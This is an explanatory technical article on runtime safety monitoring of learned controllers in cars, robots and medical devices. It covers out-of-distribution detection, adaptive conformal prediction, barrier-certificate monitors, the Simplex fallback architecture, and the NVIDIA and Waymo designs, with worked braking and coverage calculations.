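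A system that distinguishes between kinds of unfamiliar input can also respond differently to each. Hodge and colleagues note that a blurred road sign and a sign of a completely new type may need different handling. A car can slow down and capture another image of the blurred sign, but another image will not help with a type of sign the model never learned. A single unfamiliarity score is high in both cases, so the system cannot use it to choose between the two responses.

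## Predicting a safety violation instead of unfamiliarity

Balancing a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right is a standard exercise in control engineering. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether unfamiliar conditions lead to failure. They trained a small neural network to balance the pole in simulation, then changed the strength of gravity or the pole's length or mass. A run counted as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

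In many of the new settings, the pole stayed up even though the cart's movements were very improbable under the training data and would have produced a high OOD score. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, the network performed well when the mass changed, but worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths.

A monitor that stops the system whenever conditions are new would therefore stop it too often. A monitor can instead predict whether the system is about to break a safety rule.

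### Errors on familiar inputs

Models also fail on inputs that are not new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should look for the model's errors directly. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Unlike "in distribution", this has a clear boundary. When the researchers brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no obvious step at which the photographs leave the training distribution, but each answer is either right or wrong.

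Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using their knowledge of which test images were unfamiliar. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

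The 7% figure depends on how common novel images are. Suppose a model gets 6% of familiar images and every novel image wrong. If half of all images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If one in 100 is novel, it catches only 14%, because most errors come from familiar images. On an ordinary drive, the proportion of novel images is probably closer to one in 100 than to half.

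Detecting errors directly is also hard. In the runway tests described earlier, Dario and colleagues included an error monitor that records the range of the detector's internal features on images the detector handled correctly, then rejects any image whose features fall outside that range. On ordinary test images, this monitor caught about a fifth of the errors and wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. The OOD monitor caught about as many but wrongly rejected 15%. With heavy random noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the error monitor, which used features from the same network that the noise had disrupted, missed 94% of those errors.

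Novelty detectors have similar problems in robotics. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five of them predicted a robot policy's failures with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failures and on successes) of 0.54 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second model, trained on images and text, to screen out harmless anomalies, and reports a 17% gain in accuracy on one benchmark. For aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a network's prediction if the internal features that its output normally relies on are missing.

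Even a perfect error detector would raise unnecessary alarms, because many errors do no harm. A car that misjudges a distance by one metre is in no danger if it has 50 metres to spare. Lin and colleagues therefore monitor the behaviour of the whole system.

### A safety rule and its margin

Their method requires a rule that a computer can check. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. It can express "keep more than c metres from every obstacle for the next H steps" as

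□[0,H] (d > c),

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and □ means "always". Other operators express "eventually" and "until", as in "drive slowly until the obstacle is far away".

Each rule has a robustness value ρ, which measures how comfortably the system satisfies it. For the distance rule, it is the smallest margin over the period:

ρ(t) = min (d(t′) − c), for t′ from t to t + H.

Suppose c is 0.3 metres and the distances over the period are 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60 metres. The closest approach is 0.45 metres, so ρ is 0.15 metres. The system keeps the rule if ρ is positive and breaks it if ρ is negative. The same method works for an insulin pump. If the rule is that glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL for the next half hour and the lowest predicted value is 82 mg/dL, the margin is 12 mg/dL.

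Rules that combine several quantities need more care. In the cart-pole test, ρ is the smaller of 12 minus the pole's angle and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre, which compares degrees with units of length. When the cart is centred, the angle has no effect on ρ until the pole leans more than 9.6 degrees. Engineers can avoid this by rescaling the margins before comparing them.

### From a predicted margin to an alarm

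At each step, a neural network takes the vehicle's last five states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five. The monitor calculates the margin ρ̂ from this prediction and raises an alarm if ρ̂ is less than C(t), an allowance for error. Five steps later, the monitor can calculate the true margin ρ. The difference ρ̂ − ρ is how much the prediction overstated the margin, and the monitor adds it to a list of past errors.

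Ordinary conformal prediction would set the allowance once, at the 90th percentile of errors on held-out data. This gives the right coverage only if new data are exchangeable with the held-out data, which is not the case after a shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the percentile after every observation:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t)).

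Here δ is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and e(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance (a miss) and 0 if it did not (a hit). The allowance C(t) is the 1 − δ(t) quantile of past errors, so a lower δ(t) means a larger allowance.

With δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δ(t) from 0.10 to 0.055, which raises the allowance from the 90th percentile of past errors to the 94.5th. A hit raises δ(t) from 0.10 to 0.105 and shrinks the allowance slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so δ(t) holds steady on average only when one prediction in ten is a miss.

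Gibbs and Candès prove that, over any T steps,

|(1/T) Σ e(t) − δ| ≤ (max{δ(1), 1 − δ(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the miss rate approaches δ. The proof needs no assumption about the data. If δ(t) falls below zero, the allowance becomes infinite, so the next prediction cannot be a miss and δ(t) rises. If δ(t) goes above 1, every prediction is a miss and δ(t) falls. So δ(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change is γ times the sum of δ − e(t), that sum is bounded.

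Only an excess of misses matters for safety. With δ(1) = δ = 0.10, the same argument shows that the number of misses is at most 10% of the steps plus (0.10 + γ)/γ. The added term is 3 misses for γ = 0.05 and 21 for γ = 0.005, the value Lin and colleagues used.

A large step size looks better by this measure, but it makes the allowance unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower δ(t) from 0.10 to −0.035. The allowance is then infinite for the next seven steps, so the alarm stays on regardless of what the car does.

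### The two racing-car studies

In their first study, Lin and colleagues simulated a small racing car driving round a square of corridors, each 20 metres long and 1.5 metres wide. A neural network steered the car using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner. The car had to stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls over a five-step horizon. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers removed three or five of the readings or added random noise to them.

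They compared adaptive conformal prediction with three alternatives. Point prediction uses no allowance, and ordinary conformal prediction uses a fixed one. Robust conformal prediction, from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, enlarges the allowance to cover a shift up to a size chosen in advance.

The table gives the results with five readings missing. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The warning time can be at most five steps.

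| Method | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| Adaptive conformal with incremental learning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |

Adaptive conformal prediction had the same recall as ordinary conformal prediction here. The large improvement came from incremental learning, or retraining the trajectory predictor on cases it got badly wrong. The system saves these cases, groups them by similar movements, and trains a new predictor for each group. It also keeps the old predictor, because a retrained one did better at corners but became less accurate on the straights. At each step, the system uses whichever predictor best matches the car's recent movements.

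The adaptive method was more useful with the strongest noise. It raised recall from 0.90 with ordinary conformal prediction to 0.96, but lowered precision from 0.79 to 0.61. Incremental learning brought precision back to 0.79 and raised recall to 0.98. It did not do the same for the missing readings, where precision fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Fewer predictions in that test were bad enough to be saved, so the new predictors had less training data and the allowance stayed large.

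The second study put a car on a two-lane track with moving traffic. The researchers trained its controller with one other car on the track and tested it with up to five. The rule was to stay more than 5.4 metres from every other car over the same horizon. These are the results with up to five other cars:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
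| Ordinary conformal | 0.90 | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| Robust conformal | 0.77 | 0.71 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| Adaptive conformal with incremental learning | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

The full method missed only 2% of violations, but about 40% of its alarms were false. Some of the violations were also harmless. The lanes are five metres wide, so two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes break the 5.4-metre rule without touching.

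The retrained predictors had the advantage of learning from the unfamiliar conditions, and the researchers chose different training settings for different kinds of shift. A car that loses five laser readings for the first time would have only the adaptive allowance, which had a recall of 0.56. The researchers excluded runs shorter than 25 steps, which removes the quickest crashes. Nothing in either study acted on the alarms, so the results do not show how many collisions a warning of up to five steps would prevent.

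The comparison with robust conformal prediction is hard to interpret. The shifts were larger than that method accounts for, so its guarantee did not apply. But its allowance was large enough only 36% to 52% of the time, compared with 64% to 92% for ordinary conformal prediction. This is odd, since a method that accounts for a shift should give larger allowances than one that does not.

### How much the guarantee promises

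The bound of Gibbs and Candès applies to the average over a long run and guarantees little about the next moment. With γ = 0.005 and δ(t) starting at 0.10, it takes 23 consecutive misses to make the allowance infinite. The guarantee permits such a streak, even though the streak is more than four times as long as the monitor's horizon for predicting a collision.

Misses also tend to cluster where driving is hardest. In the corridor study, the original predictor made its worst errors at corners. If corners took up 10% of the driving time, a monitor could be wrong at every corner, right everywhere else, and still meet its 90% target.

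Lin and colleagues also prove that if the monitor never raises an alarm, the system satisfies the safety rule in at least about 90% of time steps on average in the long run. The rate approached 100% in their simulations, but the proven figure is far too low for a car.

Enforcing a long-run average can also make the allowance less steady. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies this conflict under stable conditions. A method with exactly a 10% chance of a miss at each of 10,000 independent steps would have about 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method with γ = 0.005 can never have more than 1,021. To stay under that limit, it must sometimes enlarge the allowance because recent predictions were unlucky. Gui and colleagues prove that any method that forces the average to converge faster than 1/√T must make its allowance less steady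 in this way. With a fixed step size, adaptive conformal prediction converges at a rate of 1/T, so its allowance keeps fluctuating even when nothing has changed.

Guarantees over shorter periods need more assumptions. The original guarantees required the size of the shift to be known, the data to follow a particular kind of random process, and the prediction model to stay fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these three requirements with a method that adapts to the size of the shift. Its result applies to short-term coverage only if the chance of a miss changes smoothly with the allowance.

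The most serious limitation of the racing studies is that they assume the monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and every obstacle. Removing laser readings affected the controller but not the monitor, which still received the car's true position. On a real car, the same fault could hide an obstacle from both. The predicted margin would be large, so the monitor would raise no alarm. It might even count its prediction as correct, because it would check it against a margin measured with the same faulty sensor.

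Acting on alarms distorts the monitor's record, as it does with sepsis alerts. If an alarm makes the car brake, the actual margin will usually be larger than predicted. The monitor counts this as a success and reduces its allowance, even though the prediction might have been correct if the car had not braked.

In medicine, the adaptive method suits glucose control best, because a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes soon shows whether a half-hour prediction was right. For a sepsis score, each correction would come too late for most of the patients affected.

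### Testing a learned safety certificate

A different kind of monitor controls the rate of false alarms and needs no prediction of the future path. It relies on a barrier certificate, a function B(x) of the system's state that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region. Its expected value must also never rise from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). For example, B(x₀) = 0.02 guarantees at least a 98% chance. (Control barrier functions, which are related, restrict a controller's actions directly.)

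Engineers can fit B to data with a neural network, but the condition on its expected value may then fail in situations that the data did not cover. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this condition while the system runs. They use a betting game like the one described earlier for p-values. The stake M starts at 1 and changes at each step:

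M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t)[B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))]).

The bet λ(t) depends only on past values of B. It grows when B has been rising and drops to zero when B has been falling. A cap of 1/B(x(t)) keeps the stake from going negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected stake never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α during a run is at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm goes off at a stake of 20. For a monitor that always bets at the cap, the stake equals B(x(t))/B(x₀), so a rise in B from 0.02 to 0.40 would trigger the alarm.

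This guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning engineers can check the stake at every step without raising the false-alarm rate above α. The method needs no model of how the system moves and no calibration data, but like the racing-car monitor, it assumes the state is measured correctly. It resets the stake at the start of each run, so false alarms can still add up over many runs.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. For two valid certificates with α = 5%, no starting state had an alarm rate above 0.9%. For two invalid certificates, about 80% of starting states had alarm rates above 5%. With a monitor that always bets at the cap, only 18% and 24% of starting states had alarm rates above 5% for the two invalid certificates.

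A system can remain safe even when its certificate is invalid. With one invalid certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none left the safe region. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when a system is heading towards unsafe behaviour, because it does not predict such behaviour directly.

Both effects appeared in tests on a robot arm with a learned controller. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the arm's hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With an alarm that stopped the arm, this happened in 19 runs, mostly because the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the alarm. The number of completed tasks fell only from 12 to 10, because the faults already prevented most runs from completing the task.

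The reduction to 19 required a threshold that favours early alarms and allows a false-alarm rate of up to 27% per run. With the standard threshold, which limits the rate to 10%, the arm left its workspace in 40 runs.

### Estimating risk from noisy observations

Neither of these monitors allows for errors in the measured state. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hidden Markov model, which specifies the possible states, the probability of moving from each state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor can use a series of noisy observations to calculate how likely each hidden state is, and then estimate the chance of a violation within a set number of steps.

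One example from Skurka and colleagues is deciding whether to land an aeroplane while vehicles move near the runway. If the camera images imply a 40% chance that a vehicle is waiting at the edge, and the model gives such a vehicle a 20% chance of driving onto the runway, the risk is 8%. But the 20% may be badly wrong if engineers have seen few such vehicles. The researchers therefore give each probability of moving between states as a range, and the monitor uses the values that produce the highest risk. With a range of 10% to 30%, it would report 12%.

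If the true probabilities lie within these ranges, the reported risk is never lower than the risk an ideal monitor would calculate from the exact model and the same observations. This guarantee applies to each estimate, whereas adaptive conformal prediction controls only a long-run average. However, the ranges come from a finite number of simulated runs, and the proof that they converge to the true probabilities requires the number of runs to grow without limit. The proof also assumes that engineers have listed the system's states correctly.

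In a benchmark with two robots, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences, while a model with probability ranges almost always overestimated it. In the smaller benchmarks, the cautious monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, except in a version of snakes and ladders where the researchers had withheld some state variables. A regression model and a conformal method were both less accurate, though the conformal method was designed for systems without random behaviour.

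The cautious monitor is fast enough for small problems, producing an estimate in about 20 milliseconds with 2,161 states. In a landing benchmark with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Street traffic would involve many more states, since five nearby vehicles with only ten possible positions each give 100,000 combinations.

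## Switching to a simpler controller or a safe stop

An alarm prevents harm only if something safer takes over in time. Control engineers have a standard design for this, the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simpler baseline controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student drives as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident.

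The design was originally meant to make software upgrades safer. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) wanted engineers to be able to install new control software while a system was running. They demonstrated the design on a machine that deposits thin films for semiconductor manufacturing.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose one program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

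No such quick check exists for a steering command. Sha's solution is to carry out the command if the simple controller could still cope with the resulting state. The Boeing 777 works roughly like this. Its normal flight-control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can fly it stably. Sha also gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. The patient is a part of the system that nobody can verify, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

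### The switching rule

Suppose the decision module runs at fixed intervals. Let f(s, a) be the state one interval after the system takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action the baseline would choose. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the baseline's recoverable region R as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the baseline never leaves:

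if s ∈ R, then f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

The decision module accepts the learned controller's action a if f(s, a) ∈ R, and otherwise hands control to the baseline. A system that starts in R then stays in R. The module has checked that any action it accepts leads to a state in R, and when it rejects an action, the baseline's action also leads to a state in R. The proof uses no facts about the learned controller, so nobody has to verify the neural network.

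For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the baseline can be full braking. With the braking assumed in the fog example (half a second of delay, then 5 m/s²), a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 50 metres to stop, 10 during the delay and 40 while braking. If the module runs every 0.1 seconds and the car isn't accelerating, the gap shrinks by 2 metres between decisions. A car with 51 metres left would have only 49 at the next decision, too few to stop. The baseline must therefore take over once the gap falls below 52 metres.

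In general, for speed v, decision interval T, brake delay τ and deceleration b, the handover distance is

d = vT + vτ + v²/(2b).

| Speed | Handover distance, braking at 5 m/s² | Handover distance, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 16 m | 26 m |
| 72 km/h | 52 m | 92 m |
| 108 km/h | 108 m | 198 m |

The right-hand column could describe a slippery road, or a baseline that brakes gently for the passengers' comfort. A gentle baseline has a smaller recoverable region, so it has to interrupt the learned controller much earlier.

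The rule also has to allow for what the learned controller might do before the next decision. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for that 0.1 seconds, the car ends up slightly closer and moving slightly faster, so the handover distance at 72 km/h rises from 52 to 53.4 metres.

These distances are too long for ordinary traffic, where cars at 72 km/h follow each other much more closely than 52 metres. A designer can shorten them by assuming that the car in front cannot stop instantly. If it brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least another 25 metres before it stops, and the required gap falls to 27 metres. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, which is false if the car in front hits a stationary lorry.

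Engineers seldom know f exactly, but Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply the rule. A designer can shrink R by the most the state could change in one interval, simulate the next interval, or compute every state the system might reach in it and switch if any lies outside R. A cautious method switches too often, while an exact one leaves no safety margin. In simulations of a small electricity grid, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that the system switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. Switching that late is efficient for a grid, but in a car it would mean an emergency stop every time.

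Proving that a baseline is safe from every state in R can also be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The system keeps a backup plan that it has already checked and accepts a new action only if it can find another safe backup plan to follow that action. Otherwise, it carries out the old plan. Even the baseline can then be a neural network. In simulations, such networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally proposed unsafe commands.

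### Switching back

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off after a handover until a person re-enabled it. This rule would strand a car after one bad output from its network. Returning control as soon as the danger passes could cause rapid switching back and forth. A separate release threshold solves the same problem for a car in patchy fog.

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, uses a stricter condition for returning control to the neural network than for taking it away. One version simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if the simulation triggers no further handover. A simpler version waits until the system is well away from the switching boundary.

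They tested the simpler version on a simulated rover, a disc 20 centimetres wide that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a 1-centimetre allowance for gaps between its sensors gives a threshold of 0.41 metres. The baseline takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than that, and returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

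While the baseline drives, the network keeps generating actions without carrying them out, and the system retrains it with a large penalty for any that would have led out of the recoverable region. The baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for an average of about 16 seconds in those runs. That is a long time, since a run with the original network alone lasted about 14 seconds.

The retraining worked well. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 starting points, ending a run if the network proposed an unrecoverable action. Before retraining, 100 runs ended this way and 865 reached the target. After about 71,000 retraining updates, only eight ended this way and 970 reached the target. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these results show improvement only on a layout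 the network had already trained on.

Training a network behind a safety switch can leave it unsafe without the switch. In a related experiment, researchers trained networks to balance a pole, replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one from the baseline and using the safe action as the training example. When they tested these networks alone, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for such actions completed all 1,000 runs. The corrected networks seem never to have learned which of their own actions were dangerous.

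The second main test was an artificial pancreas, which automates insulin delivery. Its baseline turns the pump off, which is weaker than braking because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The decision module therefore simulates the patient with the pump off and rejects any dose after which glucose could still fall below 4 mmol/L (about 72 mg/dL).

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Both the patient and the safety check were mathematical models, and the researchers leave differences between a model and the real system to future work. Turning off the pump protects only against low glucose. If the pump stays off for long, glucose rises, which is also dangerous.

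### Simplex in simulated traffic

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied the design to driving in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* and called the result Simplex-Drive. A network trained by trial and error handles ordinary driving. The baseline works out which velocities would lead to a collision given how the surrounding vehicles are moving, known as velocity obstacles, and chooses a velocity outside that set. In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the researchers report that the combination always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the network strayed towards unsafe states. They also prove the design correct, but such a proof holds only for traffic that moves as the baseline assumes.

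A car can drive safely at every moment and still fail to complete its trip. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or waste so much of its fuel budget that it could not finish. Over 108 runs, the car completed 44% of its trips both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor, which detected none of the faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete the trip raised this to 73%.

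The Simplex result was almost inevitable, because that monitor received no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. It still shows that the switch enforces only the rules its designers wrote down. For example, a car can drive into a street closed for a fire without breaking any rule about distance or speed.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum and a small rover. The neural network runs under Linux, while the monitor, the simple controller, and the control of sensors and motors run in a separate partition of the same chip, so a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side should not reach them. The monitor also switches to the simple controller if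 the network's output arrives late. This matters because the hardware that speeds up neural networks is fast on average but can have long, unpredictable delays.

### The production designs of NVIDIA and Waymo

NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car whose driver must supervise it. A learned end-to-end network does the core driving, turning camera images directly into driving actions. A classical software stack runs in parallel, and NVIDIA describes that stack's perception and planning as safety-certified.

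In a January 2026 talk transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that lets the learned model drive when its confidence that the model can do so safely is very high, and otherwise returns control to the classical stack. A diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) is consistent with this. It shows signs of anomalies and uncertainty, along with safety guardrails, feeding into a choice between the network's validated plan and a fallback plan.

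This resembles Simplex, but a network's confidence does not measure whether the classical stack can still recover the car. A confident network can be wrong, as the tests of confidence scores showed, and one with low confidence may hand over control only after the classical stack can no longer keep the car safe. The guardrails may include a check for recoverability, but NVIDIA's documents do not give the switching rule.

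The classical stack is also much more complex than bubble sort, and Huang said it took five to seven years to build. Engineers can trace its decisions, an advantage over an end-to-end network, but no one has proved the stack safe on every road.

As measures of effort, NVIDIA's brief reports more than 22,000 safety monitors, 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and 20,000 hours of safety test data. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA had the highest overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, assessed in 2025. That score covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane-keeping, so it is weak evidence about the switch between the two stacks. The documents do not report how often the evaluator switches, how often it fails to switch when it should, how long a switch takes, or how quickly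 drivers respond when both stacks struggle.

The last of these matters less for a driverless car, which has no driver to rely on, and the others matter more. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes plans to use the same pair of stacks in a Level 4 robotaxi. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, has assessed how NVIDIA plans to manage safety for its Level 4 system, but the assessment doesn't give a failure rate.

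Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a different arrangement. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer independent but also "AI-based", and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

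A learned monitor can probably judge complicated scenes that a hand-written rule couldn't handle. But it has a training regime of its own, and Simplex was appealing because the component that made the final decision was simple enough to verify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an underlying model that produces both the car's proposed paths and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, one misreading of the scene could lead the system to both propose a bad path and approve it. Waymo doesn't explain how much the layer relies on them, or what the car does after a path is rejected.

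Waymo's public safety figures are for the whole system. It reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Waymo does not report in either document how many paths the layer rejects, how many of those were safe, or how many dangerous paths it misses. Readers can't infer these numbers from the crash record, because if the driving model almost never proposes a dangerous path, a layer that does nothing would produce nearly the same record as an excellent one.

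Waymo argues that the layer is necessary. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He may well be right, but he gave no comparison, and Waymo competes with companies that build such systems.

Researchers still favour the stricter version, in which the safe controller is verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with such a controller for vehicles that use large general-purpose models. Building a verified controller that can handle a busy city junction remains an open problem.

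### When the monitor cannot see the danger

Like the racing-car studies, the proof behind Simplex assumes that the monitor receives the true state. Suppose an error as large as the one in the rain experiment, almost 9 metres, makes both the network and the monitor overestimate the gap. At 72 km/h, the monitor would read 52 metres when only 43 remained. Even with a perfect baseline controller, the car would hit the obstacle at 30 km/h or more.

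The usual response is to use sensors that fail in different ways. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and radar, which works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A monitor that measures the gap by radar could catch a camera's error in fog. This helps unless several sensors fail at once from the same cause, such as a fault in a shared computer, power supply or software update.

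Some dangers don't show up in any sensor's measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies monitors for mobile phone networks whose measurements an attacker can influence. A monitor only needs to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, not its whole state. But if a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, every monitor that relies on those measurements must either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one, even with more computing power or a better model.

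A car can end up in this position without an attacker. Its sensors produce the same data whether a child or nobody is standing behind a parked van. The safe response is to consider every state that fits the measurements and prepare for the worst one. For a van 15 metres ahead, the table of speeds for fog gives a limit of 36 km/h. A car that follows this rule avoids the child, but it also slows down for thousands of vans with nobody behind them.

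The monitor can also have accurate measurements but an incorrect model of the vehicle's physics. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, so the original baseline controller and switching rule may no longer work. If worn brakes or a wet road halve the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a car that hands over about 52 metres from an obstacle hits it at roughly 50 km/h. Their design adds robust control to handle such changes. A simpler precaution is to assume poor brakes from the start, but the car must then keep longer gaps even on dry roads.

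### Stopping safely

For a driverless car, the last fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping. The braking example treats a stopped car as safe because its only hazard is the obstacle ahead, but on a real road there is also traffic behind. If a car at 72 km/h brakes at 5 m/s², a driver 20 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to brake at almost 7 m/s² to avoid hitting it. An emergency stop for a false alarm is therefore itself dangerous. A stopped car can also block a fire engine, a tunnel or a railway crossing.

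Pulling over is often better, but it takes longer and needs more of the car's sensors and software to be working. It can also be the wrong choice, as in the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the car tried to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

A car can have several fallbacks and use the best one that is still available. Pulling over is possible in fewer states than braking in the lane, because it requires a gap in the next lane and somewhere to stop. So the car should try to pull over first, and keep checking that it could still brake in its lane if the gap closes.

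*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) tested such a layered design in simulation, with a Mazda research planner initially in control. One baseline controller had to reach a roadside stopping place, and another only had to avoid collisions. In one run, the pull-over controller took over and began to merge ahead of a neighbouring car. When a different car braked, the collision-avoidance controller took over. It handed control back when the braking ended, 3.5 seconds into the simulation, and the automated car finished merging and reached the stopping place. In another run, the braking left less room, so the car merged behind its neighbour instead. Both runs ended well, whereas a single emergency stop would have left the car in a traffic lane.

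### Handing over to a person

A Level 3 car must still be able to stop if its driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. Stopping from 72 km/h takes 52 metres. If the car gives the driver 10 seconds to respond, it travels another 200 metres, so it must make the request at least 252 metres before the obstacle. A map can give that much notice of roadworks, but a camera will rarely spot a fallen ladder from so far away, so the car has to handle sudden hazards itself.

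The takeover times in the review by Liang and colleagues show why the wait has to be long. In the slowest study, drivers took almost 20 seconds on average, about twice a 10-second deadline. At this speed, the car would travel nearly 400 metres in that time. These times measure only when drivers resume control. A driver who has just looked up from a book may have both hands on the wheel before understanding why they need to take over.

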